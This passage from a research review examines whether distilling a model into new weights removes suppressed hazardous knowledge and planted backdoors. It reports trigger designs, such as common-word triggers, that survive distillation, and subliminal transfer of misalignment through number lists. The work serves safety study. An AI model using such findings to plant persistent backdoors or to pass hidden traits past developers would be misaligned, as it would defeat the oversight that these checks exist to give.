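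Most runs used $\beta = 0.1$, so the noise was small. At $\alpha = 0.6$, for instance, the student starts with 0.4 times each of the suppressed model's weights plus 0.06 times a random one. The relearning tests suggest that UNDO students recovered only part of the teacher's hidden knowledge, even though Stanton and colleagues' image classifiers returned to their teacher's solution from a much noisier mixture.

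Larger values of $\alpha$ gave students that relearned more slowly but took longer to repair. In the language experiments, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute used, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ made a noticeable difference. In arithmetic, $\alpha$ had to be at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement. The value of $\beta$ mattered much less. Shrinking the weights without adding any noise could also work, so damaging the whole network seems to be enough, regardless of how it is done.

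Lee and colleagues scored robustness from 0, for a model that has only gone through unlearning, to 1, for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. A score of about 0.5 took around 30 percent of the compute needed to retrain on filtered data. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60 to 80 percent of that compute and labels on 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues give the same figures in the version published later in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

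The actual saving is uncertain because compute is measured in training steps. A distillation step takes more computation than an ordinary training step on the same amount of text, since the teacher has to process the text as well. If teacher and student are the same size, this adds roughly a third, so a run with 60 to 80 percent as many steps would use about 80 to 107 percent as much computation. This estimate applies to the arithmetic experiments, where both kinds of training used the same batch size. In the language experiments, the distillation batches were smaller, which reduces the computation per distillation step. None of these figures includes the computation used to train the teacher, though in practice the developer will usually have trained it already.

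Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO at $\alpha = 0.6$ with other methods meant to withstand finetuning. Sharpness-Aware Minimization favors weights where small changes have little effect on the outputs, and RepNoise adds noise to the network's internal representations of the unwanted material. Both performed well immediately after unlearning but deteriorated considerably over 500 steps of relearning. UNDO was more robust to relearning in both the language and the arithmetic experiments.

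### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

The most realistic experiment used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues wanted to remove its ability to answer the biology and cybersecurity questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They suppressed this ability with MaxEnt or RMU and then applied UNDO. They attacked the resulting models with seven kinds of finetuning, which varied the data, question format and text length.

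UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects and with both suppression methods, but it lost most of its advantage over rival methods. Its students scored 4.88 percent lower on average on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and other methods had a similar tradeoff between general ability and robustness.

The main difficulty was repairing the student. Lee and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ with no added noise and measured MMLU accuracy after distillation.

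| $\alpha$ | Share of each weight kept | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 100% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 49% |
| 0.35 | 65% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so 25 percent is no better than guessing. The main comparison uses $\alpha = 0.25$, which only multiplies every weight by 0.75.

They blame too little training. Gemma-2-2B had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and they could distill on only 300 million, or 0.015 percent as many. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the small models had needed about 35 percent of their pretraining data to recover in the language experiments and 20 percent in arithmetic. The explanation seems reasonable, and a company with its own pretraining data and much more compute could test it. Until someone does, the evidence for randomly initialized students comes from models of 100 and 300 million parameters, because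 the Gemma student kept three quarters of every weight.

### Whether cheap removal is possible

In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee presents the paper more as an argument that no low-compute method will work than as a new method. A network learns weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many capabilities, so what looks like a single capability can't be taken out as a separate part. Removing it would require rebuilding much of the structure around it, and Lee expects the compute needed to grow with the amount that has to change. He suspects that robust, low-compute unlearning of a finished model may be an incoherent goal, at least for current networks.

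He thinks that robust removal requires enough damage, but that damage alone isn't sufficient, and that the amount required probably depends on the model's size, its training and the capability. So a developer can't take a value of $\alpha$ from Lee's small models and assume it will work elsewhere. The student still has to recover the wanted behavior and then pass a relearning test.

The oracle experiment strongly supports the claim that matching the right outputs doesn't remove a capability. The prediction that no low-compute method will ever work goes well beyond that evidence. Lee himself mentions an alternative called gradient routing, which confines chosen material to a small set of weights during training so that developers can remove those weights later. Developers must decide before training what they might want to remove, so the method doesn't help with a model that already exists.

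Huu-Tien and colleagues are more optimistic about repairing existing models. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2026), they propose a lightweight method that adds random noise, and report that it makes unlearned models significantly more robust while preserving their performance on both wanted and unwanted material. To refute Lee, such a method would have to withstand relearning attacks as strong as his.

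### What carries over to triggers

Unlearn-and-Distill is at most indirect evidence that distillation removes backdoors. In the language experiments, half of the distillation text was Korean. The MaxEnt teacher responded to it with a nearly uniform distribution, and the loss trained the student to do the same. The student therefore had about as many examples of failing at Korean as of succeeding at English. When a backdoor's trigger is absent from the distillation data, the student has no examples of any response to it.

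Suppression is itself a conditional behavior. A model whose Korean has been suppressed predicts normally on other text but produces noise on Korean. Huu-Tien and colleagues treat unlearning similarly, as a problem of backdoor attack and defense. On this view, Lee and colleagues' students faithfully copied a conditional behavior because its trigger appeared throughout the data.

The suppressed-capability results are still evidence that a teacher can have a capability in its weights without passing much of it to a randomly initialized student. But the developers had first cleaned up the teacher's outputs on exactly the inputs where the capability would have shown, which they could do because they knew what they wanted to remove. Nobody can do this for a trigger they haven't found, so the teacher's ordinary outputs will still contain any faint traces of it.

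A closer comparison leaves the teacher unchanged and removes the unwanted examples from the distillation data. Lee's team tried this informally. It worked for English and Korean but failed in a small model trained on simple children's stories, where the student still did well on a type of story the team had removed from the data. The team attributes this to the remaining stories being similar enough to the removed ones that the teacher's probabilities still carried information about them. Suppose a teacher has learned that a company has data centers in two cities, and the developers delete every sentence about one of them from the distillation data. Given the text "the company's data center is in", the teacher still assigns both cities a high probability, so the student learns about both.

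This bears on Lee's account of why random students should be safe. In his essay, he speculates that networks mostly interpolate within their training data, so a random student that learns only from safe outputs would have to extrapolate to reach a hidden capability. He extends the idea to deceptively aligned teachers. The children's stories suggest that a student can readily learn a capability from the remaining data. So do Behrens and Zdeborová's students, which reproduced arbitrary labels for sequences missing from their training set. In this respect, a trigger that is a random string of characters is probably more like Korean, while one made of common words or a familiar topic is more like the stories.

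The WMDP experiment is closer to distillation on ordinary inputs than the small-model experiments are. It used educational web text, Wikipedia and general chat transcripts as distillation data, and deliberately included no hazardous material. But the developers had already suppressed the hazardous knowledge in the teacher, and the student started from the teacher's shrunken weights.

Fast relearning is also weaker evidence of an inherited backdoor than of an inherited language. Korean takes a great deal of text to learn, so fast relearning is good evidence that a model already had some ability in it. A backdoor may be as simple as printing a fixed phrase after a fixed string, which even a clean network can learn from a few examples. Slow relearning would be reassuring, but fast relearning wouldn't show that the student had inherited anything. The attack success rate before any finetuning,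 together with the false trigger rate, is a more useful measurement.

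## Backdoors that vanish and backdoors that survive clean distillation

A planted backdoor tests the proposal more directly than a suppressed language does. Researchers can distill the teacher on clean inputs, show the student the trigger and count how often the backdoor behavior appears. The results depend mostly on how much ordinary inputs have in common with the trigger. The student usually doesn't acquire the backdoor when they share almost nothing, but it often does when ordinary inputs contain some or all of the trigger, even if it starts from new weights.

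### Rare triggers in image classifiers

Junhoo Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, planted four standard backdoors in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. (Bruce Lee, who led the unlearning experiments, is a different researcher.) BadNets pastes a small fixed patch onto the image, Blend lays a faint pattern over all of it, Refool adds what looks like a reflection, and WaNet warps the image slightly. Each trigger makes the classifier output a target class the attacker chose. The researchers then distilled each backdoored teacher into a smaller network on unmodified photographs. The attack success rates, in percent, were as follows.

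| Backdoor | ResNet-50 teacher | ResNet-18 student | ResNet-18 teacher | Half-width ResNet-18 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.11 | 0.11 | 99.00 | 0.12 |
| Blend | 99.89 | 0.10 | 99.64 | 0.12 |
| Refool | 97.73 | 0.80 | 96.37 | 0.98 |
| WaNet | 99.98 | 0.09 | 98.25 | 0.58 |

With 1,000 classes, a classifier that has no backdoor will put about 0.1 percent of images in any one class. Most of the students' rates are at that level, and the rest are under 1 percent. The students also learned their ordinary task. The ResNet-18 students of backdoored teachers classified 70.4 to 71.0 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 70.5 percent for the student of a clean teacher.

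Lee, Kim and colleagues don't say what weights the students started from. The students can't simply have been copies of their teachers, because the architectures differ. The training recipe (a learning rate of 0.2 after a short warm-up, and 100 passes through the data) is typical of training from random weights, and a half-width ResNet-18 isn't a standard pretrained model. So the students very probably started from random weights, which makes this the best available evidence for the proposal in its original form.

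### Earlier defenses and attacks

*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proposals to remove backdoors by distillation from Yoshida and Fujino (2020) and Li and colleagues (2021). Li's method, neural attention distillation, finetunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean labeled images, then trains the original network to match the copy's internal attention patterns. The student therefore starts distillation with all of the backdoored weights.

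*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the current proposal. The student started as a copy of the teacher with about a fifth of its weights replaced by random ones, mostly in the later layers, and learned only from the teacher's outputs on 2,500 unlabeled images. Across six backdoors in classifiers of small color photographs, the mean attack success rate fell from 97.2 to 3.7 percent, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. In traffic-sign classifiers, the rate fell from 97.5 to 0.5 percent, while ordinary finetuning on the same number of labeled images left it at 54.9 percent.

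Pang and colleagues' students mostly lost the backdoors even though they kept about 80 percent of the teacher's weights. This is a little surprising, because Stanton and colleagues' image classifiers had returned to their teacher's solution even from mostly random weights. Stanton and colleagues averaged every weight with a random one, while Pang and colleagues randomized only some of the weights. Nobody seems to have checked whether that explains the different results.

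Hard labels removed the photograph backdoors about as well as soft ones did, and the choice of images mattered much more. When Pang and colleagues used photographs from another collection, the backdoor triggered by faint random noise kept a success rate of 61.8 percent. When they used pictures of traffic signs, the warping backdoor kept a success rate of 83.9 percent. For three backdoors with faint triggers, adding more photographs from outside collections raised the success rate. They suggest that some pictures from the internet contain slight noise resembling those triggers. If they are right, the student was learning the backdoor from images that nobody had tampered with.

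Attackers can also design backdoors to survive distillation, as Ge and colleagues did with image backdoors in 2021. According to De Muri and colleagues, the attacker in that work tests the trigger on stand-in students and has to know exactly which data the real student will use.

The results above are for students that copy the teacher's outputs. Copying its internal features is riskier. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* describes a test in which researchers uploaded a backdoored classifier to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, downloaded it from a second account and trained a student to match its internal features. The trigger still worked on the student, which supports Redwood Research's advice to let the student learn from outputs alone.

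### Rare triggers in language models

De Muri and colleagues collected six backdoored versions of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. They distilled each one into a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a set of instructions. Another language model judged the replies to 300 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies with the trigger and, in brackets, without it.

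| Trigger | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 23.3 (2.7) | 0.7 (3.0) |
| Any one of "BadMagic", "OpenAI" and "2024" | 10.3 (5.0) | 4.3 (4.3) |
| All three of those together | 36.7 (5.3) | 3.7 (4.3) |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0 (4.7) | 5.7 (3.7) |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 19.3 (3.3) | 5.0 (2.0) |
| "SUDO" | 93.3 (12.7) | 2.0 (1.3) |

All six students stayed below 6 percent. For "Current year: 2024", the student's two rates differ by six requests out of 300, which could easily be chance. De Muri and colleagues found that the trigger words were rare or absent in Alpaca's instructions, appearing in at most about 1 percent of them, so distillation gave the student almost no information about the triggers.

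Five of these teachers had weak backdoors before distillation. The teacher with three alternative triggers produced only 5.3 percentage points more harmful replies with a trigger than without, so there was little backdoor behavior to pass on to its student. The "SUDO" result is more convincing, because a backdoor that worked 93 percent of the time almost disappeared in the student. The year trigger resembles the one in Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents, but here it unlocks answers to harmful requests.

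Each student was a finished chat model from the same family as its teacher, rather than a randomly initialized network, and it already refused harmful requests before distillation. To behave well on a triggered request, it only had to keep refusing. A randomly initialized student would have to learn to refuse from the teacher's outputs, and few everyday instructions call for a refusal. It might therefore comply with harmful requests with or without the trigger. Its attack success rate alone would then look like evidence of a surviving backdoor, but its false trigger rate would show that it also complied when the trigger was absent.

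Sumit and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Their trigger was the string "tq", which made the backdoored model reply with a fixed refusal sentence. They also tried six other two-letter strings on each model, since a student that refuses at any odd string hasn't learned the teacher's particular trigger. Their main measure, selectivity, is the refusal rate on the trigger minus the average rate on the other strings. When none of the 3,000 distillation prompts contained the trigger, selectivity was within 0.4 percentage points of zero in every family.

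The backdoor often reached the student when 150 of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, but the teacher wasn't always necessary. Sumit and colleagues trained other students without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the refusal for the 150 triggered ones. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor about as well this way as through distillation. Only the smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, needed the teacher.

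The students' triggers also worked mostly in the position where they had appeared in the training data. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of a prompt also refused 44 to 89 percent of prompts with the trigger in the middle, while their students refused only 10 to 14 percent.

These experiments are fairly reassuring about accidental exposure. For the Qwen student, 60 triggered prompts out of 3,000 were not enough to transfer the backdoor, even with the trigger always at the end. A trigger that occurs once in 100 million examples would appear about three times in a distillation set of 300 million. But Sumit and colleagues changed the number and the share of triggered prompts together, so they can't say which matters. They also studied only one short string.

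### Triggers made of common words

De Muri and colleagues suspected that the six backdoors had disappeared only because their triggers were rare. They therefore made triggers from three words that are each common in ordinary instructions but almost never occur together, so the backdoor stays hidden in normal use. Each word on its own still shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly toward the backdoor behavior, much as the partly active trigger did in the two-weight illustration. The student trains on thousands of these small shifts and learns to associate each word with the behavior, and these associations add up when all three words appear together.

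Newer Llama teachers complied with nearly every triggered request. Their students' attack success rate was 23.9 percent after distillation on Alpaca and 59.9 percent after distillation on a collection of real conversations, with false trigger rates of 1.9 and 6.4 percent. A second backdoor, which made the teacher reply in French, transferred more strongly, at 62.8 percent on Alpaca. De Muri and colleagues then tried other pairs of models on Alpaca, with these results for the students.

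| Teacher and student | Harmful replies with trigger (without) | French replies with trigger (without) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3 (45.3) | 49.7 (1.7) |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3 (5.1) | 62.8 (1.9) |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7 (21.1) | 68.6 (3.3) |

The results for harmful replies are mixed. The Mistral student answered harmful requests equally often with and without the trigger, so it had lost some of its safety training rather than acquired a backdoor. Lost safety training also explains much of the Qwen student's high rate of harmful replies. The French results are much clearer. Using a different pretrained model does not protect against this kind of trigger, since the French backdoor worked on two thirds of triggered prompts in Mistral, which comes from a different company and had its own pretraining.

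The Llama 2 pair is the best comparison for the six earlier backdoors because the students and the distillation data were the same. The backdoor triggered by common words worked in the student 25.3 percent of the time, while none of those with rare triggers worked more than 5.7 percent of the time. The common-word backdoor was also stronger in the teacher, where it worked 96 percent of the time, and this could explain part of the difference. But the "SUDO" backdoor worked 93 percent of the time in its teacher and barely transferred to the student.

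De Muri and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. They removed every Alpaca example that contained any of the three words, distilled on the rest, and then returned the removed examples in stages. The full trigger worked more strongly on the student as they returned more examples. Most of the effect came from examples with exactly one of the three words, which are by far the most numerous. An attacker doesn't need to know the exact data, because common English words appear in most English datasets, and the backdoors often transferred through data the attacker hadn't planned for.

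Longer training made the backdoor more effective. In one series of French experiments, the attack success rate rose from 57.8 percent after one pass through the data to 67.4 after two, 72.3 after three and 74.5 after four. The student's MMLU score stayed at about 60 percent throughout, so a developer who watched only ordinary performance would have no reason to stop early.

### Teacher probabilities and sampled text

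These students all learned from the teacher's probabilities. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared that with learning from text the teacher had written. Its teachers were a Qwen model and a Gemma model that refused whenever a trigger appeared. Its students trained on 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public set of instructions, with no triggered examples. One trigger was made of common words, and three were rare, including two numbers.

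Students trained on the teacher's text refused at most 3 percent of triggered prompts, about as often as before distillation. Students trained on its probabilities refused these percentages of triggered prompts.

| Student | Common words | "BadMagic" | "86465" | "19152" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B (same size as teacher) | 85.5 | 41.5 | 44.0 | 46.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 56.5 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 22.5 |
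| Qwen3 1.7B (same size as teacher) | 69.0 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 19.0 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Without a trigger, these students refused 2.5 to 6 percent of the time. They matched only the teacher's 1,000 most probable tokens at each step. Behrens and Zdeborová had suspected that keeping only the top few probabilities would block the transfer of memorized associations, but 1,000 is evidently too many to block it.

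This difference between text and probabilities would be expected with a small dataset. Suppose that a common word raises the teacher's chance of refusing from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The probabilities show this increase every time the word occurs. But 3,000 sampled answers would contain only about three refusals even if every prompt included the word, and a student would hardly learn a rule from three examples. Millions of answers might still transfer the behavior, but Mansurov and colleagues didn't try larger datasets, and most of their results come from a single training run.

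The rare triggers are harder to explain because they worked more than 40 percent of the time in the larger Gemma student, while Sumit and colleagues found no transfer of a rare trigger without exposure. However, Sumit and colleagues counted a reply only if it began with the exact refusal sentence the teacher had learned. All of Mansurov and colleagues' students, including the one at 85.5 percent, scored zero on a similarly strict count because they refused in their own words. Sumit and colleagues could therefore have missed the same kind of transfer.

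The students may also have learned to respond to more than the trigger. Mansurov and colleagues didn't test other odd strings, and backdoored teachers often react to them too. After training with "tq" at random places in the prompt, Sumit and colleagues' Qwen teachers refused 96 percent of prompts containing it and 51 percent of prompts containing a different pair of letters. A student that has learned to refuse strange-looking prompts would score well above zero on Mansurov and colleagues' measure but close to zero on selectivity.

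Two other explanations are possible. First, a string that is rare as a whole can have common pieces, such as the words "bad" and "magic" or the digits of a number. Second, shared initialization may have helped. Within each family, the student of the same size as its teacher started from the same pretrained model as the teacher and had the higher rate on every trigger. But those students were also larger, and no experiment here separates the effect of initialization from that of size.

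So far, the claim that rare triggers don't transfer is well supported for image classifiers but less so for language models that learn from a teacher's probabilities. None of these studies tested a language model that started from random weights.

### Patterns that ordinary images already contain

Distilling into new weights doesn't help if the distillation data already contains examples of the backdoor's behavior. Besides their four standard backdoors, Lee, Kim and colleagues built two whose triggers are natural patterns. One is a pattern in a small corner of the image, and the other is a broad arrangement of light and dark across it. A few percent of ordinary photographs already fit each pattern, and the teacher learned to assign them the target class. The attacker can later edit any other image to fit the pattern.

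These backdoors worked on nearly all triggered images in the teachers. After clean distillation with the same training recipe that had removed the four standard backdoors, their success rates were 96.2 and 96.7 percent in the ResNet-18 students and 94.8 and 99.0 percent in the half-width ones. They also survived in students with quite different designs. In a small transformer trained for 300 passes through the data, the rates were 88.4 and 96.2 percent.

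To find out why, Lee, Kim and colleagues picked out the four internal channels that contributed most to the target class on triggered images, then ranked how heavily clean images use those channels. The channels ranked between the 1st and 21st percentiles for the standard backdoors, and between the 28th and 79th for the natural patterns. The standard backdoors relied on parts of the network that clean images seldom use, so the student rarely needed to reproduce them to match the teacher on clean images.

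However, the natural-pattern behavior can hardly be called hidden. The corner pattern fits 5 percent of the training photographs, and the light-and-dark pattern fits 3 percent. In the larger teacher, accuracy dropped from 76.7 percent to 73.1 with the corner pattern and to 74.6 with the light-and-dark pattern. These drops of 3.6 and 2.1 points are close to the roughly 3.8 and 2.3 points expected if the teacher misclassified every photograph that fits its pattern. So the teacher was probably assigning the target class to one ordinary photograph in every 20 or 30, when only one in 1,000 belongs to it. A developer who counted how often the teacher gave each answer might well notice. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a rarer pattern, but Lee, Kim and colleagues found that rarer patterns can transfer less well.

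Giving correct labels more weight also helps. About 30 percent of the students' training loss came from the photographs' true labels and the rest from the teacher's outputs. When Lee, Kim and colleagues weighted the two equally, the corner backdoor's success rate in the half-width student fell from 94.8 to 52.5 percent, but the light-and-dark backdoor's rate fell only from 99.0 to 94.8 percent. They think this second backdoor overlaps with features that help to recognize certain classes, which would make it hard to remove without damaging ordinary performance.

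Lee, Kim and colleagues also varied the distillation images. Photographs from a different dataset, COCO, transferred both backdoors completely. Computer-generated images transferred them at rates of 94.8 and 100 percent, even though students trained on these images classified only about 15 percent of real photographs correctly. With photographs from just 50 ImageNet classes, the rates were 94.7 and almost 100 percent if those classes included the attacker's target. When they left the target class out of the distillation data, both rates dropped to zero.

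Lee, Kim and colleagues conclude that removing the target class removed the images the backdoor needed to transfer. This explanation seems incomplete. By their own account, photographs that fit the corner pattern are spread fairly evenly across classes, so leaving out one class should remove only a small share of them. And nobody had chosen the COCO photographs to represent the target class. The student trained without that class may simply have had no output for it, or may have learned never to use it. They don't say whether the output was there. The control suggests that developers can block such a backdoor if they know which answer it produces, but it isn't strong evidence about how the backdoor transfers.

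### Which case an unplanted behavior would resemble

These researchers all planted the behavior they studied. Whether clean distillation would remove a conditional behavior that arose on its own depends on the kind of trigger, and there are arguments both ways.

A string like "tq" is unrelated to anything else the network does, whereas the condition for an unplanted behavior would have to come from features the network learned for other reasons. The agent in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, for example, changes its behavior once it expects no more corrections. A language model that did this would need to recognize its situation from clues such as the date, the wording of the request, or signs of testing. Each clue is common in ordinary text, and only the combination is rare. Such a condition closely resembles a trigger made of common words, which is the kind that survived clean distillation.

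On the other hand, ordinary training would have worked against such leaks. De Muri and colleagues removed prompts containing the trigger words from the clean part of their teachers' training data, so those teachers were never trained to behave normally when only one of the words was present. A model with an unplanted behavior would have had plenty of that training, because the individual clues are so common. Training would have corrected any shift large enough to affect the model's performance. It might not have corrected very small shifts, since tiny probabilities contribute little to the training loss, but a student can pick these up from soft labels. A process that stayed completely inactive until the clues were nearly conclusive would leave no trace in the teacher's ordinary outputs.

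Some unplanted behaviors instead resemble the natural image patterns. A classifier that recognizes cows partly by the grass around them learned this from ordinary photographs, and a student will find the same pattern in its own data. A more worrying example is a predictor that gives false answers when nobody can check them. If the distillation prompts include many questions whose answers nobody can check, the student will learn to imitate the false answers. The developers could remove them only by recognizing that they were false, and the student's starting weights would make no difference.

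Other behaviors may depend on a trigger as isolated as a random string, such as a strange response to a phrase that appeared in a few training documents. Clean distillation would probably remove these behaviors.

Safety researchers worry most about a model that acts differently when it believes it is unobserved, and the trigger for that behavior seems closer to a common word than to a rare string like "tq". If so, the near-zero rates for rare triggers make clean distillation look safer than it would be in practice, at least for students that learn from probabilities. Researchers could help test this without waiting for such a behavior to arise. They could plant a backdoor whose trigger is a situation described in many ways, train the teacher thoroughly to behave normally when only some of the clues are present, and then distill the teacher into a randomly initialized student and a pretrained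 one. If the randomly initialized student still acquired the backdoor, it would have come through the teacher's ordinary outputs despite the training meant to keep it out of them.

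## Why traits pass through unrelated data when teacher and student start from the same weights

A developer who distills a suspect model into one of its own earlier checkpoints may get a harmful student even from harmless data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that students picked up a teacher's traits from lists of numbers and other data in which neither people nor language models could find any sign of those traits. The effect appeared when teacher and student had the same starting weights, and a short calculation explains much of why. *Nature* published a version of the work in April 2026.

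### Owls and lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues make the teacher and the student from the same language model. The teacher is a copy with a system prompt, which is an instruction the model reads before every conversation. The prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls. The researchers ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a replication by Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), one request lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more values, and the teacher's answer begins 654, 823, 571. A filter removes any answer that contains anything besides numbers in the requested format. To make the student, the researchers finetune the original model on the remaining requests and answers, without the system prompt.

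The researchers test the student by asking for its favorite animal in many different wordings. They compare its answers with those of the original model and of a control student trained on numbers that the original model wrote without a system prompt. They include the control because finetuning on numbers might by itself change a model's favorite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect with several animals and trees. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with cats on an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model chose cats in 3.1 percent of 2,000 answers and the control student in 2.9 percent. The student of the teacher that favored cats chose them in 91.1 percent, about as often as the teacher.

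These students learned from sampled text alone, but in Mansurov and colleagues' backdoor experiments, 3,000 sampled answers transferred almost nothing. One likely reason for the difference is that the preference for cats is active whenever the teacher writes, not only after a trigger, so it can slightly shift the odds of every number.

Cloud and colleagues also transferred misalignment from a teacher that had become misaligned after finetuning on insecure code. The teacher wrote step-by-step reasoning for math problems, and the researchers removed any that was incorrect or showed misalignment. The student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Misalignment also passed through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*,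 describe the misalignment that transfers this way as diffuse and the effects as modest, so the 91 percent for cats shouldn't be taken as typical of more worrying traits.

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano transferred its preferences to a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not to one based on Qwen2.5. If the filter had missed ordinary hints about owls in the numbers, Qwen should have been able to learn from them too. The researchers also looked for hints directly. They asked language models to classify the data by trait, gave other models many examples to read, and inspected many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

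Traits also passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint, which would explain the transfer. For language models, a shared initialization usually means a shared pretrained model, which has already learned a lot about owls and numbers. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

### One small step from shared weights

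Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that predicts this dependence on the starting weights. In the theorem's simplest form, the teacher and student both start at weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small training step $\Delta_T$. Let $f(x)$ be the network's outputs on an input $x$, and $J(x)$ the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $f(x)$ with respect to the weights. Because the step is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta_T$.

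The student trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, averaged over the distillation inputs. One gradient step at learning rate $\eta$ changes its weights by

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\,\Delta_T$$

The inner product of the two steps is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. Here it is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T \rVert^2\big] \geq 0$$

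A squared length can't be negative, so to this approximation the student's step never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's step left its outputs on those inputs unchanged. If the teacher's step was a gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, even though the student has never seen the data used to compute it. Soft labels with the KL divergence put another matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$, but that matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the conclusion is the same.

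A network with two outputs makes this less mysterious. Suppose one output is a number and the other is how strongly the network favors owls. Let $u$ be the gradient of the number output with respect to the weights, and $v$ the gradient of the owl output. The teacher takes a small step $\varepsilon v$ to favor owls more, which moves its number output by $\varepsilon(u \cdot v)$. The student copies the new number by taking the step $\eta\varepsilon(u \cdot v)\,u$, and its own owl output changes by

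$$\eta\,\varepsilon\,(u \cdot v)^2$$

Training on the teacher's outputs never pushes the student away from the teacher's trait. If training the teacher to favor owls also lowers a number it outputs, then training the student to output a lower number makes it favor owls more, because the two outputs are linked in the same way both times.

Now suppose the teacher started from different weights, where the gradients are $u'$ and $v'$. Its number output moves by $\varepsilon(u' \cdot v')$, and copying that movement changes the student's owl output by $\eta\varepsilon(u' \cdot v')(u \cdot v)$. If the two networks are unrelated, this product is as likely to be negative as positive. The student also has to copy the differences that existed between the networks before the teacher learned about owls, and these are usually much larger than the effect of one small step. If the architectures differ as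 well, the two sets of weights don't correspond, so the inner product of the two steps isn't defined.

A nonnegative inner product doesn't mean every behavior transfers. In the earlier illustration with two weights, suppose both networks start at $a = b = 0$ and the teacher takes a small step in the direction $(3, -12)$, where the change in $b$ creates the backdoor. The outputs on clean inputs don't depend on $b$, so training on those inputs moves the student only along $a$. The inner product is positive, but the student acquires none of the backdoor. A conditional behavior that has no effect on the teacher's ordinary outputs might therefore not transfer, even with a shared initialization. Real networks probably separate their behaviors less cleanly, since the same weights contribute to many of them.

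The theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment either. The system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights, so the teacher never takes a step $\Delta_T$. The same reasoning applies approximately if a small change to the weights would have had much the same effect as the prompt. It applies more directly to the teachers that Cloud and colleagues finetuned to have a trait, although finetuning takes many steps and the theorem covers only one.

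### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The network has ten class outputs, one per digit, and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher is trained to classify digits using only the class outputs. The student is then trained only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to classify digits even though it is never trained on a digit, a label or the teacher's class outputs.

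Li and colleagues repeated this with several controls.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No distillation | 8.37% |
| Same start, only the auxiliary output layer trained | 8.37% |
| Same start, only the hidden layers trained | 73.11% |

All of the network's outputs depend on the same hidden layers. As the teacher learns digits, its hidden layers change, and the auxiliary outputs change with them. When a student learns to copy the auxiliary outputs, its hidden layers change in a similar way. Its class outputs still have their original random weights, but those are close enough to the teacher's to work with the changed hidden layers.

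A student with different starting weights was bound to score close to chance. It is never trained on its class outputs, so which of them responds to a 7 depends on its random weights. Averaged over many random starts, such students would score 10 percent however much they had learned about shapes. The control confirms that the student's class outputs work only with a shared start, but it can't show that a student with new weights learns nothing from its teacher. Training a new classifier on the student's hidden layers, as Sarnthein and colleagues did with their students of random teachers, would test that better.

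The successful student in this experiment starts from the same random weights as the teacher, and that is enough for it to learn digits from noise. It would still look fresh to most developers, because its weights are random, it has never been trained on digits, and no test before distillation would find any trace of the teacher's training. A developer could easily create such a student by accident. Training code often fixes the random seed, the number that determines the random draw, so that others can repeat a run. Rerunning the code with the same architecture and seed would then give the student the teacher's starting weights. For this purpose, a network is fresh only if its weights come from a new draw, which takes no extra compute.

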